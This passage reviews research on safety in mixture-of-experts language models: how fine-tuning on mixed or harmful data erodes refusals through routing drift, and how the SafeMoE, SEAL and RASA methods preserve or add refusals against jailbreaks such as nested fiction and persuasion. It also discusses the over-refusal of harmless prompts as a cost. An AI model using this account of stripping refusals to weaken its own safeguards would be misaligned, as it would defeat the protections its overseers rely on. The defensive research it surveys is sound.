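If training leaves the router weights unchanged, $\Delta W$ is zero but the middle term, $W \Delta h$, remains. The logits then change whenever $\Delta h$ has a component outside the null space of $W$. The rest of $\Delta h$ can still change an expert's output without changing the routing.

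Training can also add refusals without updating any router. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) trained only the shared experts and left the routers and routed experts frozen. This changed at most 0.25% of the parameters and lowered attack success rates by up to 60%, while the average score on five capability benchmarks fell by at most 1.4%. Routing could still change in these models, because the shared experts' outputs enter the residual stream and reach later routers.

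### Drift and lost refusals in SafeMoE

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite change, in which fine-tuning erodes refusal, in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *SafeMoE*, which is also the name of its method. They fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on ordinary instructions and, separately, on a summarisation task mixed with a smaller number of harmful examples.

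At intervals during training, they ran harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and recorded the routing at the last token of each request. If $p$ is the original model's routing distribution in a layer and $q$ the fine-tuned model's, the drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{E} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Unlike routing divergence, it has no upper limit and depends on which distribution comes first.

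Routing drift grew during training, and so did the share of answers that the classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled unsafe. The two were strongly correlated in all three models. Both also rose when the training data were harmless, though less than when they were harmful.

The correlation is weaker evidence than its small p-values suggest. Successive checkpoints of one training run are not independent, and any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate. The number of training steps, for example, would probably correlate with unsafe answers too. Kim and colleagues also measured drift only on harmful requests, so the results do not show whether routing on harmless requests drifted just as far.

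In the main experiments, fine-tuning changed only the attention components, through small added matrices called LoRA adapters. The routers and experts kept their original weights, so all the drift came from $W\,\Delta h$. The drift was larger in OLMoE's upper layers. This could be because changes to attention accumulate in the residual stream, so later routers would receive more altered inputs whatever the subject. Kim and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models distinguish harmful content only after the middle layers.

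In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues report a more direct test. When they gave a fine-tuned model the original model's routing weights, its answers became less harmful. This test changes the routing without further training, so it gives better evidence than the correlation does that part of the safety loss happens through changes in routing. But the slides show the result only as a curve, without exact figures or a comparison with another imposed route.

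### The routing penalty and its results

SafeMoE adds a penalty for drift. In the notation used here, with $z^{(\ell)}(x)$ for the fine-tuned model's gate logits in layer $\ell$ and $z_0^{(\ell)}(x)$ for the original model's, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}} = \frac{1}{|D|\,L}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\frac{z_0^{(\ell)}(x)}{\tau}\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\frac{z^{(\ell)}(x)}{\tau}\right),$$

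where $D$ is a set of 100 harmful requests and $L$ the number of layers. The penalty applies to the last token of each request. It uses no answers, so the model never sees a refusal during this step.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the penalty concentrates on highly ranked experts. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, raising the top logit by 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.040 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.073 at $\tau = 0.5$. Raising the bottom logit by the same amount gives a penalty of 0.006 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.002 at $\tau = 0.5$.

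Kim and colleagues record the original routing once, then alternate ordinary training with rounds of penalty steps, by default one round per pass through the data. On OLMoE, this added 17 seconds (2.1%) to an 809-second run. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to JailbreakBench requests. The last column shows the best result from four defences designed for dense models.

| Model | Task in the training data | Original | After fine-tuning | With SafeMoE | Best other defence |
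|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Summaries | 0 | 62 | 5 | 13 |
| OLMoE | Database queries | 0 | 64 | 17 | 33 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Summaries | 3 | 49 | 0 | 11 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Database queries | 3 | 37 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Summaries | 0 | 70 | 1 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Database queries | 0 | 72 | 4 | 21 |

Task scores fell by at most one point compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The loss is small partly because Kim and colleagues chose $\tau$ to keep it near 1%, though they tuned the other defences under a similar limit.

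After fine-tuning on harmful examples alone, five larger models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x22B) gave unsafe answers to 67–84% of the requests, compared with 2–8% when the training included the penalty.

The penalty also lowered unsafe answers from 58% to 2% when fine-tuning changed all of OLMoE's weights. Kim and colleagues see this as confirmation that routing is central, since training could now alter the experts directly. But the penalty could also alter every component that affects $h$, including experts in earlier layers.

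Applying the penalty only to OLMoE's upper eight layers was about as effective as applying it to all layers. This does not show that refusal is located in the upper half, because keeping a late router's input stable also restricts changes in the layers below it.

### Safety training that changes the route

Changing the routing might be an easy way to train a model to refuse. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this an "alignment shortcut" in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. If a jailbreak sends tokens to experts that help produce a harmful answer, training can lower its loss by correcting those experts or by sending the tokens to experts that already favour refusal. Top-k selection could reinforce this rerouting, because an expert that no longer runs on a prompt receives no training signal from it. A later jailbreak might then reach the uncorrected expert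 by another route.

To test this idea, Liang and colleagues trained all of OLMoE's parameters to refuse jailbreaks. They then made the trained model use the original model's routing to process each prompt, but let it write its answer normally. They compared the results with those of their own method, RASA, which trains selected experts and keeps the routers fixed. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged harmless. The share of the gain kept is calculated from the other figures.

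| Type of jailbreak | Original model | Full training: own route → original route | Gain kept | RASA: own route → original route | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 47 | 99 → 61 | 27% | 100 → 94 | 89% |
| Nested fiction | 10 | 100 → 54 | 49% | 100 → 96 | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 → 55 | 41% | 100 → 96 | 95% |

Restoring the old route removed between half and three-quarters of the gain from full training. The reported drop in Mixtral was similar, at about 40 points. The new route therefore matters to the trained model's behaviour. But full training must also have changed refusal in other ways, because the trained model still gave more harmless answers than the original even when both used the old route.

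Full training also badly damaged OLMoE. Adding the changes in the ablation table to the RASA scores shows that the fully trained models refused 72–100% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 17% for the original model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 62% to between 1% and 37%. Forcing an old route on a model that has changed this much may disrupt it simply because its new experts and attention no longer suit that route.

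Restoring the original route is a much milder test for RASA because it changes little. RASA's experts learned to refuse along routes set by a frozen router, and its final routing stayed close to the original. A more informative experiment would send the original model's tokens along the fully trained model's route. If the original model then refused the jailbreaks, the new route alone would be enough to cause refusal.

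### Routing before and after safety training

Liang and colleagues also compared each trained OLMoE with the original on the same jailbreak prompts. The KL divergence from the original routing was 0.022 to 0.054 after full training, but 0.004 to 0.006 after RASA. Both methods made nearly every answer harmless, so a large change in refusal does not require a large change in average routing.

This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found in a model with fixed weights, where refusals and compliant answers to the same request follow similar routes. Routing may drift more after full training because the model itself changes more, including by refusing harmless prompts and losing mathematical ability.

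The experts that Liang and colleagues regard as unsafe ran 15–18% less often after full training and 5–7% less often after RASA. Even the larger drop seems too small to fully explain why harmful answers almost disappeared, unless a few tokens matter far more than the rest.

### How RASA trains experts and routers

RASA starts with pairs of prompts that express the same harmful intent: a plain version that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. For each expert, Liang and colleagues subtract the activation rate on the plain prompts from the rate on the jailbreaks. They select the experts with the largest differences, about 10–15% of those in a layer, and call these experts "safety-critical", although this comparison is almost the reverse of the one that defines the control group in *SAFEx*.

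Training then alternates between two steps. The first freezes the routers and trains only the selected experts to answer jailbreaks with varied refusals. The second freezes the experts and trains the routers to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar p^{(\ell)}_{\mathrm{plain}}\,\|\,\bar p^{(\ell)}_{\mathrm{jailbreak}}\big),$$

where each $\bar p$ is an average over a batch of prompts. SafeMoE keeps each request near its own earlier route, whereas RASA moves the average route of jailbreaks toward that of requests the model refuses.

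After training on all three types of jailbreak, OLMoE gave harmless answers to 98–100% of them and Qwen3-30B-A3B to 100%. General test scores mostly held steady. Over-refusal rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3, a considerable drawback for users with harmless requests. Training on one type of jailbreak transferred poorly to the others. Across both models, harmlessness rose in six of the twelve comparisons and fell in the other six.

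Liang and colleagues then removed one training step at a time. The figures below show the percentage of harmless answers that models trained on nested fiction gave to nested-fiction jailbreaks. The ablation figures were calculated from the reported changes.

| Training | OLMoE | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 |
| Routers only | 8 | 6 |
| Selected experts only | 90 | 100 |
| Both, in alternation | 100 | 100 |

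Training only the routers had almost no effect. If the route of a refused request were enough to cause refusal, moving jailbreaks toward that route should have increased refusals. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal depends mainly on which experts run. It is not conclusive, because matching the average routes need not match those of individual prompts, and Liang and colleagues do not report how close the routes became in this condition.

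In another test, putting only the retrained experts into the original OLMoE raised harmless answers from 10% to 74%. So changing the experts can produce most of the gain without training the routers.

The evidence that RASA selects the right experts is less convincing. Returning the selected experts to their original weights lowered harmlessness from 100% to 31%, while doing the same for an equal number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. But RASA had trained the selected experts and few others. In OLMoE, the experts selected at any point made up 23–26% of the total, so about three-quarters of a random set would never have changed, and the test mainly confirms that reversing the training removes its effect.

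Training random experts is a better control, and it worked just as well in OLMoE on the type of jailbreak used in training. It also raised over-refusal by 22 to 72 points more than RASA did across the two models. Liang and colleagues argue that training random experts worked by disturbing the routing, but they report no restoration test for the models trained this way. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that training can add refusal through many different sets of experts and the choice of experts mostly affects the side effects.

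The selection of experts in each batch may reflect the unusual wording of particular jailbreaks more than a lasting role in refusal. In OLMoE, between 86% and 96% of the selected experts were in the first four layers, where wording affects routing most directly. When Liang and colleagues instead averaged activation differences over all batches, the top-ranked experts were spread almost evenly over the 16 layers.

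### The comparison that would decide

If preserving routing preserves refusal, routing may help cause it. But SafeMoE's penalty may also work because it limits how far the processing of harmful prompts can change. For small changes in the logits, at $\tau = 1$, the penalty in one layer is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{E} p_i\big(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z}\big)^2, \qquad \overline{\Delta z} = \sum_{j=1}^{E} p_j\,\Delta z_j.$$

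With frozen routers, $\Delta z = W\,\Delta h$, so this penalizes the squared change in the hidden state along the router's directions. In OLMoE, those directions span at most 64 of the 2,048 dimensions in each layer. If preserving any 64 comparable dimensions would also preserve refusal, SafeMoE's success is only weak evidence that refusal depends on the choice of experts.

In all six task experiments in the table above, the models fine-tuned with the penalty kept at least 94% of the usual improvement, so the penalty does not simply stop the model from learning. In some cases it also protects more than refusal. Fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered Mixtral 8x22B's score on a version of the MMLU exam from 78.9% to 66.5%, but with the penalty the score was 78.4%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting, which would also be expected from a general limit on change.

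The deciding experiment would fine-tune copies of one model on the same data, each with a different penalty. The first penalty would preserve routing on a set of harmful requests. The second would use the same requests but preserve an equal number of hidden-state directions that do not affect the gate logits. The third would limit how far the weights move from their original values.

| Penalty | Expected result if routing is the cause | Expected result if limiting change is enough |
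|---|---|---|
| On routing | Refusal survives | Refusal survives |
| On hidden states outside the router's directions | Refusal falls as routing drifts | Refusal survives |
| On weights | Refusal survives only where routing does | Refusal survives |

This works only if the penalties are equally strong. They have different units, so setting their coefficients equal would not ensure that. The experimenter could tune the coefficients until the total change in hidden states on held-out harmful requests is the same under each penalty, then compare models with equal task scores. The preserved directions should also vary as much across ordinary text as the router's directions do. Routing drift can still arise in later layers, so the experimenter needs to measure it in every condition.

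Neither Kim and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues ran this comparison. Liang and colleagues tested SafeMoE against jailbreaks and found little improvement, but the original models already answered most of those prompts, so preserving their routing was unlikely to produce refusals.

The nearest evidence comes from SafeDelta, another defence that Kim and colleagues tested. It keeps only some of the weight changes from fine-tuning, chosen to preserve both task performance and safety. On the summarisation task, it lowered OLMoE's unsafe answers from 62% to 13%. Kim and colleagues report that substantial routing drift remained in the upper layers, so much of the model's refusal survived a change in routing. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, SafeDelta lowered unsafe answers only from 70% to 47% on the same task and left them at 72% on database queries, so limiting weight changes this way is not always enough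 either.
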